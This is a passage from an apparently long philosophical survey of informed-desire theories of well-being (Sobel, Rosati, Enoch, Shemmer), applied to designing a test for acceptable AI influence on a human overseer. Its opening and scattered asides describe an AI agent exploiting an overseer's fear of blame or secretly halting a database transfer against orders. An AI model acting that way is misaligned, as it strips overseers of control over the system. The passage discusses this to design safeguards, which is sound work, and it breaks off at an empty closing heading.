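An overseer approves, corrects or halts a system, so an influence test should also be based on what A+ would want the overseer to do. Tests based on what A+ would want the overseer to want, or to have, would permit too much. Suppose the hospital overseer is proud of their technical skill and would halt the transfer only for fear of being blamed for a disaster. A+ might then want the overseer to want, above all, to avoid blame, and the first test would let the agent encourage that fear. The second test would be looser still, because it would let the agent secretly halt the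 transfer after the overseer ordered it to continue. The overseer would have intact records in the morning, as A+ wanted, but would have lost control of the system.

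## 1994: Sobel's case that no informed self can compare all lives

Both formulations assume that there could be an A+ with definite preferences among the options open to A. This assumption is harder to defend for whole lives than for a small choice, such as whether to drink from a glass. Suppose a woman of twenty-five could become a nun, a surgeon or a professional gambler. To find out which would be best for her, we ask what she would want if she knew what all three lives were like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach cannot work, mainly because no single person could know what all of someone's possible lives are like.

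Sobel broadly supports the kind of view he criticizes in the article. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), he still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available, though he did not claim to have answered every serious criticism of them. His 2016 book, *From Valuing to Value*, reprints the article and defends subjectivism, the view that things have value because people value them. Bramble, who reviewed the book under the same title, thinks the article contains the most serious objection to subjectivism of the past thirty years.

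### The argument

On Sobel's account, as on Sidgwick's, A+ needs an accurate impression of how each option would feel, as well as facts about it, to be fully informed. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it but love it once they try it, so their present indifference is a poor guide to whether eating it would benefit them.

The main argument then has five steps:

1. A's good depends on how A+ would rank the lives A could lead, and this ranking has authority only if A+ knows accurately what each life would be like.
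2. Nobody can judge some of these lives without living them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
4. Therefore, no single person can have accurate experience of every life A could lead.
5. Therefore, no A+ exists whose ranking could determine A's good.

Sobel's example is a first kiss, which a person could have had with any of several people, on many different evenings. To compare these first kisses, A+ would need to know how each would feel to someone who had never kissed anyone. But after the first few, A+ is no longer inexperienced, so the next kiss will feel different from how it would have felt to A.

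Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports that Sobel and Rosati both find the notion of being fully informed incoherent. Sobel's own wording is more careful. Bramble quotes a sentence from the 1994 article in which Sobel speaks of "substantive worries" about uniting the experience of all possible lives in one consciousness, and in 2009 Sobel recalled having argued that it was "hard to see how" anyone could do it. The careful wording suits most cases better. Having two first kisses is close to a contradiction, but human psychology is what stops a former gambler from experiencing a convent as a lifelong believer would, and a defender might try to imagine a psychology without that limit.

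If the argument works, it damages both formulations, because A+ needs to know what the lives are like whether A+ is choosing one or recommending one. Shemmer raises the objection against Railton's advice model and thinks it succeeds.

### Learning what a life is like

If step 2 is right, A+ can't learn enough about the three lives just by studying them, though that would be the easiest way. A+ could read everything ever written about convents, operating theatres and casinos, and know exactly which chemicals would be in the woman's blood when she won a large bet, and still not know enough, for the same reason that nobody can learn how much they would like pineapple from a complete chemical analysis of it.

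In a comment on the LessWrong post by crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser, someone who appears to be the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky challenges this step. He points out that if he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but that this is no reason to give him any. He would rather have A+ judge possible experiences by his current values, including the value he now places on having his future desires fulfilled. He admits that this mostly shifts the problem, since somebody still has to work out how much weight his current values give to desires he doesn't yet have.

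The heroin case shows that living a life can make someone a worse judge of it. Sobel can accept that, because his argument already depends on experience changing how people judge. But the case doesn't show that people can judge every life without living it. The pineapple case is a small reason to think they can't, and life in a convent is presumably harder to imagine than the taste of a fruit.

If A+ has to live the lives, A+ could live them one after another and remember them all. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, explains why this "serial" method fails. Suppose all of someone's possible lives include 1963, and President Kennedy is assassinated in many of them. The news shocks A+ the first time, but in the later lives A+ has heard it before, so it no longer affects A+ as it would the person whose life it is.

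Sobel therefore considers a method that uses amnesia. According to crazy88 and Muehlhauser, he presents it as the most plausible way for A+ to gain the necessary experience. A+ lives the first life and then forgets it completely. A+ lives the second life as if it were the only one, forgets that too, and does the same with each remaining life. At the end, A+ gets all the memories back and compares the lives.

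This removes the interference between lives, but Sobel finds two problems with the last step. The first is that suddenly remembering a life can be very different from having lived it. The nun valued her evenings of silence as someone who had never seen a casino. When A+ remembers those evenings, A+ also remembers thirty years of gambling and thirty years of surgery. A+ may find the silence dull or a relief, but either way A+ is reacting as someone with three pasts. A year later, Rosati also wondered whether anyone can evaluate a life except from the standpoint that life provides.

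The other problem is that the procedure might drive A+ insane. A defender who requires A+ to be sane may be left with no suitable A+ because, as crazy88 and Muehlhauser note, anyone enough like A to set a standard for A's good might go insane.

Another commenter on their post complained that Sobel's arguments treat the ideal advisor too much like a human being. A mind that could hold a million lives without strain would have no trouble with the amnesia procedure. This is a fair reply to the worry about madness, and perhaps to the one about memory. But A+'s preferences were supposed to matter to A because A+ is a version of A, and such a mind is much less like A. Each power added to make the comparison easier therefore makes it less clear why A should care about the result.

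These problems affect both formulations, since A+ has to compare the lives in either case, but they are worse for the ideal self. An advisor with three pasts can at least try to remember that A will have only one, whereas an ideal self chooses for someone with three pasts.

### Comparing two lives at a time

Campbell thinks the amnesia method can work if A+ has greater abilities. His idealized agent can live any life as often as it likes, forgets everything else while doing so, and afterwards recalls exactly how each moment felt. It then compares lives in pairs. The winner of each comparison gets two points and the loser none, and both get one point if the agent can't tell them apart.

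The points are needed because two lives can each be too close to call against a third without being too close to call against each other. Suppose the agent can't separate X from Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. X then has three points, Y has two and Z has one, which ranks the lives even though two of the three comparisons were undecided. Campbell claims that such a ranking would be accurate, but not that it would be perfectly precise.

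Campbell's agent, however, rates lives only by how satisfying they feel from the inside. Campbell assumes that there is already a fact about this, and says that the ranking would exist without the agent. The agent detects it, as a careful taster detects which ice cream they enjoy most. Campbell also accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that their informed self might not want them to live it. His agent is therefore not the A+ of a full-information account, whose preferences are supposed to determine what is good for A. At most, he has shown how an informed self could measure one ingredient of a good life.

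In a postscript written for the 2016 book, Sobel became more hopeful about pairwise comparisons. Bramble reports that Sobel now doubted that a subjectivist needs to fit every life into one consciousness. A series of comparisons between possible futures might be enough, and not every future would have to be compared with every other. Bramble remains as pessimistic as Sobel was in 1994 about getting a reasonably detailed ranking this way. Comparing in pairs reduces how much A+ has to remember, but one experience can still spoil another. For example, if A+ has a first kiss in one life, a kiss in the second life can't also be experienced as a first.

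Sobel's other suggestion was to stop comparing lives. A theory could look at a person's preferences within one life and measure how good that life is by the percentage of them it satisfies. He calls such theories "isolatable". Bramble objects that people's preferences about how their lives are going are hardly well informed if they know little about the other lives they could have led. A percentage also favours people who want little, since someone with three modest wishes, all granted, scores higher than someone who achieves most of an ambitious list. And if a theory uses only preferences within each life, it has no A+ to choose or advise, so it would replace both formulations.

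A defender could instead give up the demand for a complete ranking and have a full-information account rank only the lives A+ can compare. Few people would reject a theory of health because it didn't settle whether a man with a bad knee is healthier than a man with hay fever. But the unranked choices would tend to be between very different lives, and those are often the choices people most want help with.

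The gaps might not matter much for an influence test. The hospital overseer's A+ has to know how a database transfer will go, and a good description is enough for that. But where there is a gap, there is no informed verdict for a message to move the overseer toward or away from. Designers would need a separate rule for such gaps, because a test that permitted whatever it couldn't classify would let the AI say anything in those cases.

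### Informed selves who disagree

Sobel also objects that A has more than one informed self. People's outlooks change as they age, and full information may not remove those changes. In crazy88 and Muehlhauser's account of this "too many voices" objection, A has a different informed self at each time, and some of them may give conflicting advice. If her informed self at twenty-five prefers a life of travel, and her informed self at sixty prefers that she had settled in one place, full information alone doesn't determine which of them she should follow.

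One could pick a particular time, such as the moment of choice, but crazy88 and Muehlhauser think any such pick looks arbitrary. For an overseer's decision, the moment of choice does seem natural, since that is when the overseer has the authority to decide. It is less natural for a person's good over a lifetime, because the person will still be living with the results at sixty.

One could also combine the verdicts, but that requires a way to compare their strength. Suppose the younger informed self gives travel 9 points and settling 3, while the older gives travel 2 and settling 6. Adding the scores favours travel by 11 to 9. But the older self might give lower scores to equally strong preferences. If we double that self's scores, which leaves the order and relative spacing of its preferences unchanged, settling wins by 15 to 13. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare benefits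 to different people, and being the same person at both ages doesn't supply a common unit.

Finally, a defender could claim that all of A's informed selves would agree. This would solve the problem, but crazy88 and Muehlhauser say it is a substantive claim that needs an argument.

The disagreement is an equal problem for both formulations, because the informed selves can differ about what they would choose and about what they would recommend. An overseer, for example, may trust a system more or less after a year of working with it than before, even with the same facts. If the AI can choose which version of the overseer to consult, it can pick the one most inclined to leave it running. An influence test would therefore have to specify in advance when the overseer is consulted.

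### A parliament of informed selves

crazy88 and Muehlhauser answer the objection with a procedure based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament, vote on the available choices, and trade votes with one another. The older self might give way on travel in her twenties, for example, in return for the younger self's vote on where to live at fifty.

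They proposed the parliament while discussing coherent extrapolated volition, a plan to derive an AI's goals from what people would want if they knew more. They say that it avoids three of Sobel's four objections, counting the two problems with amnesia separately. Voting and trading combine the many voices. No member lives more than one life, so none needs amnesia, and this avoids the problems of memory and madness. They do not claim to answer the remaining objection, that A+ might think A better off dead.

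Their defence rests on the difference between defining a person's good and finding out about it. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, but a method for finding out only has to be accurate enough. crazy88 and Muehlhauser expect that they would understand their own values better if they knew how their parliaments had voted. The same distinction helps an influence test if the test treats the informed verdict as something for the AI to estimate. It helps less if the verdict is supposed to be what makes influence acceptable, because the voting rules would then partly determine which influence is acceptable.

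The paper lists several gaps in its own proposal. No member has lived all the lives, so members may misjudge what others enjoy or suffer. This is a milder form of Sobel's original worry. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Simulations accurate enough to be useful might also be beings to whom we have moral duties.

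A commenter on the post asked why we should accept a parliament for comparisons within one person when nobody accepts a vote as the final answer to comparisons between people. One problem is that votes can go in circles. Suppose one informed self ranks the convent first, surgery second and gambling third, another ranks surgery first, gambling second and the convent third, and another ranks gambling first, the convent second and surgery third. Two of the three prefer the convent to surgery, two prefer surgery to gambling, and two prefer gambling to the convent. If the members vote on one pair at a time, the winner depends on which pair comes first. Trading may break the circle, but the result then depends on what each member can offer, and someone has to design the rules for trading.

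The parliament's members must also know whether they are voting on what they would like to do themselves, as a committee of ideal selves, or on what A should do, as a committee of ideal advisors. A committee of ideal selves would still get the film-times example wrong. The parliament addresses disagreement and the limits of one mind, but it doesn't settle which formulation to use.

### Better off dead

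As crazy88 and Muehlhauser describe it, Sobel's remaining objection is that A+ has known such a high level of existence that A's life may seem too limited to be worth living. They compare A+ to a person imagining life after an accident that causes severe mental damage. The loss may seem so terrible that the person can't judge fairly how good the remaining life would be. Advising A to die could be right, since death is sometimes better for someone, but A+ might give that advice out of disappointment.

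This objection applies mainly to the ideal advisor, because A+ has to judge A's life in order to advise A. Under the ideal self formulation, A+ chooses for A+ and never has to say whether a life with A's limits is worth living. Railton expected A+ to identify with A, but while people sometimes feel tender towards their younger, more ignorant selves, they can also feel contempt for them.

A comment apparently by Yudkowsky traces the objection to a known quirk of human judgment: people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and losses typically weigh about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. He argues that any workable A+ would already need consistent preferences over outcomes, so it would stop treating A's condition as a loss. It would also have an accurate model of A's reactions, and would see that a modest improvement could bring A great joy.

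Loss aversion alone would not make A+ recommend death. Suppose A+ rates its own life at 100, A's at 40 and death at 0. Compared with A+'s own life, A's life is a loss of 60 and death a loss of 100, and doubling both losses still leaves death worse. Loss aversion would lead A+ to recommend death only if A+ counted A's life as a loss but death as no loss. Requiring consistent preferences would correct that mistake, but it would not help if full information had changed what A+ cares about. An A+ who had come to think life pointless without advanced mathematics could hold that view consistently, and Railton's corrections to A's facts and reasoning would not remove it.

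Another commenter replied that A+ would recommend raising A to A+'s own level rather than death. He thought this should always be possible, since creating A+ had already required it. But A+ has to choose among the options A actually has, and this may not be one of them. A+ is usually only imagined, and imagining her does not inform A. Even if a computer could simulate A+, that would not show that anyone could safely make the same changes to a living person.

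Shemmer argues that requiring A+ to be kind, though it might seem simpler, would be circular, because being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote their well-being, which is what the theory is meant to define. He proposes instead that A+ give only advice it could justify, at least in principle, to someone A has good reason to trust. The justification "I have known better lives than yours" would probably not be enough. This rule seems useful for an overseer too, though it adds a standard of good advice that full information doesn't supply.

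Sobel writes near the end of the 1994 article that the limits the idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). A first kiss matters partly because there is only one, and a career matters partly because it takes years that we can't get back. Someone who has lived every possible life, and has time for more, may understand these facts about A and still be unable to care about them as A does. Such an advisor could take A's limits into account and still give A the wrong advice.

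## 1995 and 1996: Rosati's case that the informed advisor is someone else

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, published a year after Sobel's article, begins with the common thought that we could choose well between possible lives if we knew what each would be like to live. She calls the position we then imagine a "birds-eye point of view", from which one person could take in all the points of view she would have in those different lives. Rosati first grants that someone could occupy this position for A's possible lives and stay sane, with clear preferences among them. A could still ask why those preferences should matter to her, and Rosati denies that A must care about them. She then argues that nobody could occupy the position.

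### How full information changes the advisor

Norlin (1995) illustrates the first objection with a woman, A, who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully what her life is like, her informed self, A+, has to grasp how uncomfortable this makes the friends, and that takes empathy. If A has no empathy, A+ can get the information only by acquiring a capacity for feeling that A lacks, and with it a concern for the friends that A does not share. A+ wants A to be more tactful, but A may reply that this is what an empathetic person would want, and that she isn't one. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

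In the bleach case, A and A+ both want to avoid being poisoned, and A+ has only learned how to do so. In this case, becoming informed changes what A+ ultimately wants.

The objection relies on internalism, the view that a person's good must be suitably connected to what can motivate that person. Defenders of full-information accounts tend to accept some version of it. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) quotes Railton, who rejects as "intolerably alienated" any account on which a person's good could leave that person completely cold, even if they were rational and aware. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* attributes to desire-based accounts in general a similar intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own. If full information gives A+ ends that are alien to A, the account fails a requirement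 that its own defenders accept. Murphy compares the problem to a familiar complaint about Rawls, that an agreement between imaginary people does not obviously bind actual ones.

In passages that Shemmer quotes, Rosati says that A+ need not be the same person as A in the ordinary sense. A can still give weight to what A+ wants, as long as A+'s position addresses the concerns that made A look for a bird's-eye view. For example, a patient choosing between two treatments wants to know what living with each would be like. Someone who knows this may be worth listening to, even if the knowledge has changed them a good deal.

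But Rosati also worries that A's personality changes so much on the way to full information that some of the new traits could be repugnant. To know what every possible life is like, A+ might have to learn what it is like to enjoy cruelty, and might lose A's horror of it.

Norlin points out that whether real people would care what their informed selves want is an empirical question. Railton expected most people to care, and in cases like Lonnie's milk they probably would. Rosati can accept that, because a full-information account is supposed to hold for everyone and her objection only requires that some people, thinking clearly, would not care.

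### Why advice does not answer the objection

According to Sobel, both he and Rosati consider the move from choice to advice an improvement. An advisor can allow for A's limits, as in the film and wine cases. But A+ also has to decide which outcomes would be better for A, and can base that decision only on A+'s own concerns.

The tactless woman's (A's) informed self, A+, would choose to be tactful, which now comes easily to her. As an advisor, A+ knows that A would find tact tiring and often get it wrong, so she might recommend something more modest that A can manage, such as not commenting on her friends' clothes. The ideal advisor formulation changes what A+'s desire is about, but the desire still comes from a concern for the friends that A+ acquired while becoming informed and that A does not have.

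Shemmer makes a related point about two neighbours. John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, but we can't infer from this that doing so would be good for the neighbour. Similarly, if A+ wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A, we would not conclude that hard work was good for A. We would suspect A+ of a perverse wish to see A suffer. Defenders of the advice model hope that A+ will feel goodwill toward A because they are in some sense the same person, but Rosati questions this connection.

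One could tell A+ to rank the options by A's concerns. A would then have no grounds to call the advice alien, since A+ would only tell her how to get what she already wants. But A+ could no longer tell her that she wants the wrong things for their own sake, and correcting such desires was Brandt's main purpose.

### An advisor without a settled character

Rosati's other objection is close to Sobel's argument from experience, but concerns A+'s character more than A+'s memory. Norlin explains it by starting with an easy choice, between licorice and peach ice cream. A person's tastes end up the same whichever she eats, so she can try both and pick a favourite. Now suppose she has to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Her choice will either develop certain sensibilities or stifle them, and normal people can fully appreciate either life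 only if they are already a certain sort of person. An A+ who could appreciate both would have to change like a chameleon, and would have no independent personality with which to prefer one of them.

The two objections reinforce each other. If A+ keeps A's character, A+ cannot fully appreciate lives that require a different one. If A+ takes on the character each life requires, A+ has no basis for choosing between them. A+ could instead develop some new character and compare the lives with that character, but A could then ask why that comparison should settle the question.

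Norlin doubts that this makes A+ impossible. He thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such a person leads to difficulties. People sometimes compare lives that called for different characters. A soldier who retrained as a nurse, for example, may have a firm opinion about which life was better for him. Rosati could answer that the former soldier now judges both lives as a nurse, but we don't usually dismiss his opinion for that reason.

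Norlin also notes that both objections target accounts on which A+ knows everything about A's options. Rosati might accept an account on which A+ knows only what A can know. The tactless woman's informed self would then know that her remarks hurt people, without feeling what they feel, and might recommend tact only as a way to keep her friends. This A+ has more authority for A than a fully informed one because it lacks the information that would have changed her.

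### Two-tier internalism

In 1995 Rosati already held that if you would want something for yourself with full information, learning this should have some "pull" for you, even if the thing itself still leaves you cold. In "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), she developed this into a requirement that she called two-tier internalism. Let C be a set of imagined conditions for judging what is good for A, such as having full information. The requirement, which Sobel quotes, then comes to this:

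- **First tier:** X can be good for A only if, under appropriate conditions C, A would care about X for her actual self.
- **Second tier:** Conditions C are appropriate only if A, under ordinary optimal conditions, would care about the fact that she would care about X for her actual self under C.

Ordinary optimal conditions are the best conditions people can normally attain for thinking about what to care about. Hawkins says they exclude being drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in a state of intense emotion. They do not include full information.

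If C is full information, then A under C is A+. X can then be good for A only if A+ would care about X for A and A, thinking clearly in the ordinary way, would care that A+ does. A does not have to care about X itself. In Hawkins's explanation of the first tier, A+ considers A's situation as someone about to take A's place, so the requirement builds on the ideal advisor formulation.

Both tiers are necessary conditions, so passing them does not prove that X is good for A. Failing the second tier shows that C was the wrong standpoint for judging whether X is good for A. X might still be good for her if she would care about it under other conditions whose authority she accepts.

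We can test the requirement with a case from Hawkins. Martha has regular spells of severe depression. Between them she is a talented artist, and she correctly suspects that the depression contributes to her art. A medication would end the depression but slightly alter her personality. She could then have healthy relationships and succeed at other things, but her art would be much worse.

Suppose that Martha's informed self knows what both lives are like and wants her to take the medication. This satisfies the first tier. Suppose also that Martha, on a good day, says it doesn't matter to her that her informed self wants this. She thinks anyone who knew the medicated life from the inside would grow fond of it, as people grow fond of most places they live in, and that this fondness has no bearing on whether she should give up her art. If that is her considered view, the second tier is not satisfied,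 and what her informed self wants does not show that the medication would be good for her.

If, instead, Martha still did not want the medication but was troubled to learn that her informed self wanted it for her, she would care about the recommendation, and it would pass both tiers. If she dismissed the recommendation only while depressed, her dismissal would not count, because ordinary optimal conditions exclude depression.

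The second tier protects people from the advice of strangers, but it can also keep their mistakes from being corrected. Hawkins borrows the example of Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil and avoids them as far as she can. Maud's informed self might know how pleasant her life could be and want her to change her beliefs. But Maud, even when calm and sober, might conclude that her informed self had given in to temptation. If her belief about the devil is false, full information would correct it, but the second tier depends on what she thinks before that happens. An influence test with a second tier would likewise depend on whether the overseer accepts the idealization.

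Hawkins concludes from Maud and Martha that the facts about a good choice may leave a person completely unmoved, and that internalism should therefore apply only to goods that a person has now, not to choices. Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, is unhappy doing it and sees no value in it. Hawkins cannot believe that writing is good in itself for Samia at present, whatever Samia would want under ideal conditions.

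If Hawkins is right, a choice can be best for A even if neither the choice nor A+'s advice moves her, so the authority objection loses its premise. Hawkins still ties Martha's good to her responses, because the relationships would be good for her only if she responded to them once she had them. But the medication would have changed Martha by then, and someone who shares Rosati's worry could ask why the changed Martha's responses should settle what the present Martha ought to do.

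### Personal ideals

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts against Rosati. As he presents her argument, these accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address questions about what kind of person to be. For example, a man with a quick temper might enjoy his outbursts but hold patience as an ideal. If A+ is just this man with more information, A+ may enjoy the outbursts too.

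Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motives. A+ would then inherit the man's ideal of patience along with his temper, and could use the ideal to criticize the temper. This answers the objection that the account leaves out ideals, but it does not settle how much weight A+ should give the ideal. Full information might also weaken the ideal instead of the temper.

Beaulieu also argues that the changes from becoming fully informed are beneficial, so they do not deprive A+ of authority. This is plausible when the change removes a simple error, such as a false belief about what is in a glass. It is harder to defend for the tactless woman's new empathy, because we need a standard for calling that change beneficial. A+'s approval can't be the standard, since A doubts A+'s judgment. We also can't call the change beneficial because it makes A's life go better, since the account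 has to define what that means. A's own approval would work, but then A+'s authority would come from A, as the second tier requires.

### What an informed self could reasonably want

Shemmer examines what A+ could reasonably want A to want, without assuming internalism, and tries four readings of Railton's proposal. In one of his examples, a man is about to drink what he thinks is gin, but the glass holds bitter lemonade, which he dislikes.

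On the simplest reading, A+ wants the man to lose his desire for the drink. But the man still thinks it is gin, so A+ would be wanting his desire to change without explanation, which is usually unreasonable. If A+ imagines the man with all of A+'s information, the man becomes another A+, and we can no longer distinguish what is good for him from what is good for A+. A+ could also imagine that the man learns what A+ wants for him. He could then change his mind for a reason, but A+ would still have no standard for deciding what to want for him.

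Shemmer's fourth reading supplies one. A+ may want the man to have a desire only if it would be rational for him to adopt that desire after learning that A+ wants him to have it. A+'s advice must therefore meet Shemmer's rule about justification to the man or, failing that, to someone he has good reason to trust. Shemmer thinks this reading also avoids the objection that nobody could hold every perspective at once, but he does not argue for this in the article.

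A+ can easily justify some warnings. If the glass held petrol, A+ could justify a warning to the man because he could check and already wants to live. Recommendations based on new tastes are harder to justify. Suppose A has only eaten chocolate ice cream, while A+ has tried vanilla and prefers it. According to Shemmer, tasting vanilla caused A+'s preference but does not justify it to A, because nothing A already wants makes vanilla the better choice. A would also prefer vanilla after trying it, but on a desire-based theory, a preference A does not yet have cannot make vanilla good for A. A+ also cannot appeal to A's general wish for pleasure, because Shemmer thinks the theory has to explain what pleasure is.

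This largely answers the authority objection, since A+ can recommend only what A could have good reason to accept. But it also makes A+ much less able to correct A. Shemmer imagines going to a Bond film because he is in the mood for action. It is a perfectly good action film, but he has a terrible time and wishes he had seen a drama. We would normally say the drama would have been better for him, yet on the fourth reading A+ could not have recommended it.

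In another of Shemmer's cases, a man hates gay people, and his informed self loses this hatred after two weeks on an island with a gay man. Most people would think the actual man's life would also go better without the hatred. But the actual man would conclude that isolation had driven his informed self insane. Shemmer thinks we must either reject the account or revise our intuitions about such cases.

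Rosati may be too strict about what A could have reason to accept. If a friend has correctly predicted for ten years which films a man would hate, her warning gives him a good reason to see something else, even if she can't explain it. A+ could have a similar record, and other people could check it. Such a record would help less with the man who hates gay people, because he might not count losing his hatred as an improvement.

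### Who chooses the standpoint

Sobel disagrees with the second tier, which he discusses together with an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motives. He argued that sound deliberation involves knowing the facts because every rational deliberator has an interest in being correctly informed. Sobel objects that this interest might give people a reason to become informed, but would not make being informed part of sound deliberation. Even if all rational deliberators wanted to look at great art, it would not follow that they deliberate soundly only while looking at it.

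Sobel considers Rosati's proposal more plausible. She lets A's concerns shape the standpoint only if they are about which forms of deliberation have authority for A. Sobel says he cannot examine her proposal adequately in the article, but his "hunch" is that A's concerns help determine what A has reason to do and should have no role in shaping the standpoint from which we work this out. On this view, Maud's distrust of her informed self could not disqualify that self.

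Sobel then needs some other explanation of why full information is the right standpoint. He says this explanation must not depend on whether A happens to care about the facts, and must not equally justify building prudence or morality into the standpoint. It must also fit the view that A's reasons come from A's own motives. He believes such an explanation exists, but does not give it there.

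## 1995 to 2025: Loeb, Enoch and the reason for idealizing at all

Any full-information account needs a reason to consult A+ instead of relying on A's actual desires. If A+'s verdict is only evidence of an independent fact, such as that bleach would burn A's throat, the reason is obvious, since A+ knows more. The reason is less obvious if the verdict defines what is good for A. From 1995 on, several philosophers questioned whether anyone had a good reason to define a person's good by informed desires. Their arguments also matter for overseers, because an influence test can use the informed verdict as evidence or as a definition.

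### Loeb's two intuitions

Loeb thought that full-information theories had survived so many counterexamples because they appear to satisfy two intuitions. The motivational intuition is that a person's good is linked to what moves that person. If a man would never care about mountaineering, however much he learned about it, it is hard to believe that mountaineering is good for him in itself. The epistemological intuition is that informed motives are better than ignorant ones. Full-information theories try to satisfy both by perfecting what a person knows while leaving the person's motives otherwise intact.

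Loeb argues that no single theory can do this adequately. In his view, Brandt's theory fails to satisfy the epistemological intuition, and Railton's idealization undermines his own internalism.

In his 1979 book, Brandt limited cognitive psychotherapy to information available at the time. Loeb objects that limiting it to the science of a person's day would make that person's good depend, implausibly, on the date. Suppose scientists in a woman's day wrongly treat left-handedness as a sign of a weak mind, and she has come to hate being left-handed for its own sake. Therapy using their science might leave her hatred in place, while the same therapy a century later would remove it.

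Railton sets no such limit, so his A+ satisfies the epistemological intuition much better. But becoming informed can change A+'s motives, as it did for the tactless woman, and weaken their link to A's. Railton can answer that A+'s motives still develop out of A's. But people's motives can develop in almost any direction if enough happens to them, so this link may not be the one the motivational intuition requires.

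If the informed verdict is only evidence, one person does not have to satisfy both intuitions. An influence test could take its aims from A and its facts from A+. For example, the hospital overseer wants the patient records intact, and A+ knows whether the transfer will corrupt them. If the verdict is instead a definition, the aims and the facts must both come from A+, so the test's designers must decide how far A+'s motives may change before the verdict stops being the overseer's own.

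### Enoch's watch

The philosopher David Enoch asked a more basic question in "Why Idealize?" (2005), whose argument Sobel sets out in detail. People who want to know the time may make sure that their watch has a charged battery and a clean mechanism, because the time does not depend on the watch and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, the reading would be right whatever the state of the battery.

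A raffle is like that second kind of watch. The winning ticket is whichever one somebody draws, so it would make no sense to train the person drawing to find the winner more reliably. Enoch thinks the same holds for any theory on which people's desires make things good for them. If nothing is good for A until A's desires make it so, those desires cannot be accurate or inaccurate about what is good for A, and giving A more information cannot make them more accurate.

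Enoch considers several other reasons to idealize. One is that informed desires give better answers. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that informed desires get such cases right. But philosophers could invent many theories that fit the same cases, so he thinks a theory needs something else in its favour.

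David Lewis had suggested that ordinary practice supports idealizing. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their reactions more once they have. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that value is already there for them to discover. They are therefore treating their informed reactions as evidence of value, which doesn't support using those reactions to define it.

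He concedes that his argument does not refute defenders who admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer informed desires as an improved replacement. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because Brandt, Railton and other prominent defenders offered their theories in that spirit.

Enoch argues that anyone else who thinks desires create value faces a dilemma. Actual desires are the natural basis for such a theory, but they get too many cases wrong. Informed desires do better, but the only good reason to prefer them assumes that value does not depend on desires.

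Designers could still use an informed verdict as evidence. They would want an informed overseer, as people want a charged watch, because it is more likely to be right. But they would have to say what the verdict is evidence of. In the hospital case, it could be evidence of whether the records will survive the night. If the overseer has to decide how much privacy patients should give up for faster treatment, there may be no independent answer for A+ to detect. If there isn't one, a definition based on A+'s verdict would still give an answer, but its designers could not recommend that answer as more accurate.

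### Sobel on wanting the real thing

In his 2009 reply to Enoch, Sobel gave the reason for full information that he had left out in 2001. He agreed that idealizing aims at facts that exist beforehand, but argued that these can be facts about what an option would be like and need not be facts about value.

Sobel illustrates this with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can take these precautions without knowing which flavour will win or which one they want to win. The precautions make sense because they give the person an accurate impression of each flavour.

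Similarly, Sobel thinks that a desire based on false beliefs is, in a sense, not really for its object. The woman wants to marry her sweetheart as she imagines him, but he isn't like that. Sobel accepts that we can still naturally say she wants to marry him. But he argues that her desire doesn't respond to what the marriage would be like, whereas an informed desire would. So someone who believes that getting what we want is what benefits us has a reason to look at desires that are really for the things we would get.

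Sobel also doubts that philosophers adopted informed desires just to get answers they already believed. It is very hard to know what a highly informed person would want, so anyone choosing a theory for its answers would have picked one whose answers were easier to predict.

Enoch also claimed that actual desires are the natural starting point. Railton wanted a person's good to engage that person, and Enoch thinks this has to mean the actual person. Sobel replies that people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and it would be strange to avoid asking because the answer might produce an unfamiliar desire. People often feel alienated from some of their actual desires, so giving authority to all of them would be a poor way to avoid alienation.

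This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only part of many idealizations. It explains why A+ needs an accurate understanding of the options, but not why A+ should have the maximally coherent desires that Smith required. Sobel also says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot provide an accurate forecast, and in his 1994 article he doubted that anyone could have such a forecast for every possible life. The reply also doesn't address Rosati's objection that A may have no reason to care what A+ wants, since a desire for the right thing can still be somebody else's.

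Sobel's rationale appears to favour the ideal advisor formulation, although Sobel does not say so. If A+ wants the expensive wine because of how it tastes to A+, this desire is not really for what A would get, whereas an advisor's desire would be.

Enoch maintained in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that idealizers had not yet escaped his objection. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that both critics and defenders overlook the very different roles idealization can play in such theories.

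If Sobel is right, an informed verdict can define acceptable influence without any independent truth about what the overseer should decide. An overseer who continues the transfer because they mistakenly believe that the database repairs itself wants a different transfer from the one available. A test that uses the verdict as evidence doesn't need this defence, but an informed verdict can still be valuable there for Sobel's reason, which is that the overseer accurately understands what continuing and halting would each involve.

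### Murphy's defence of actual desires

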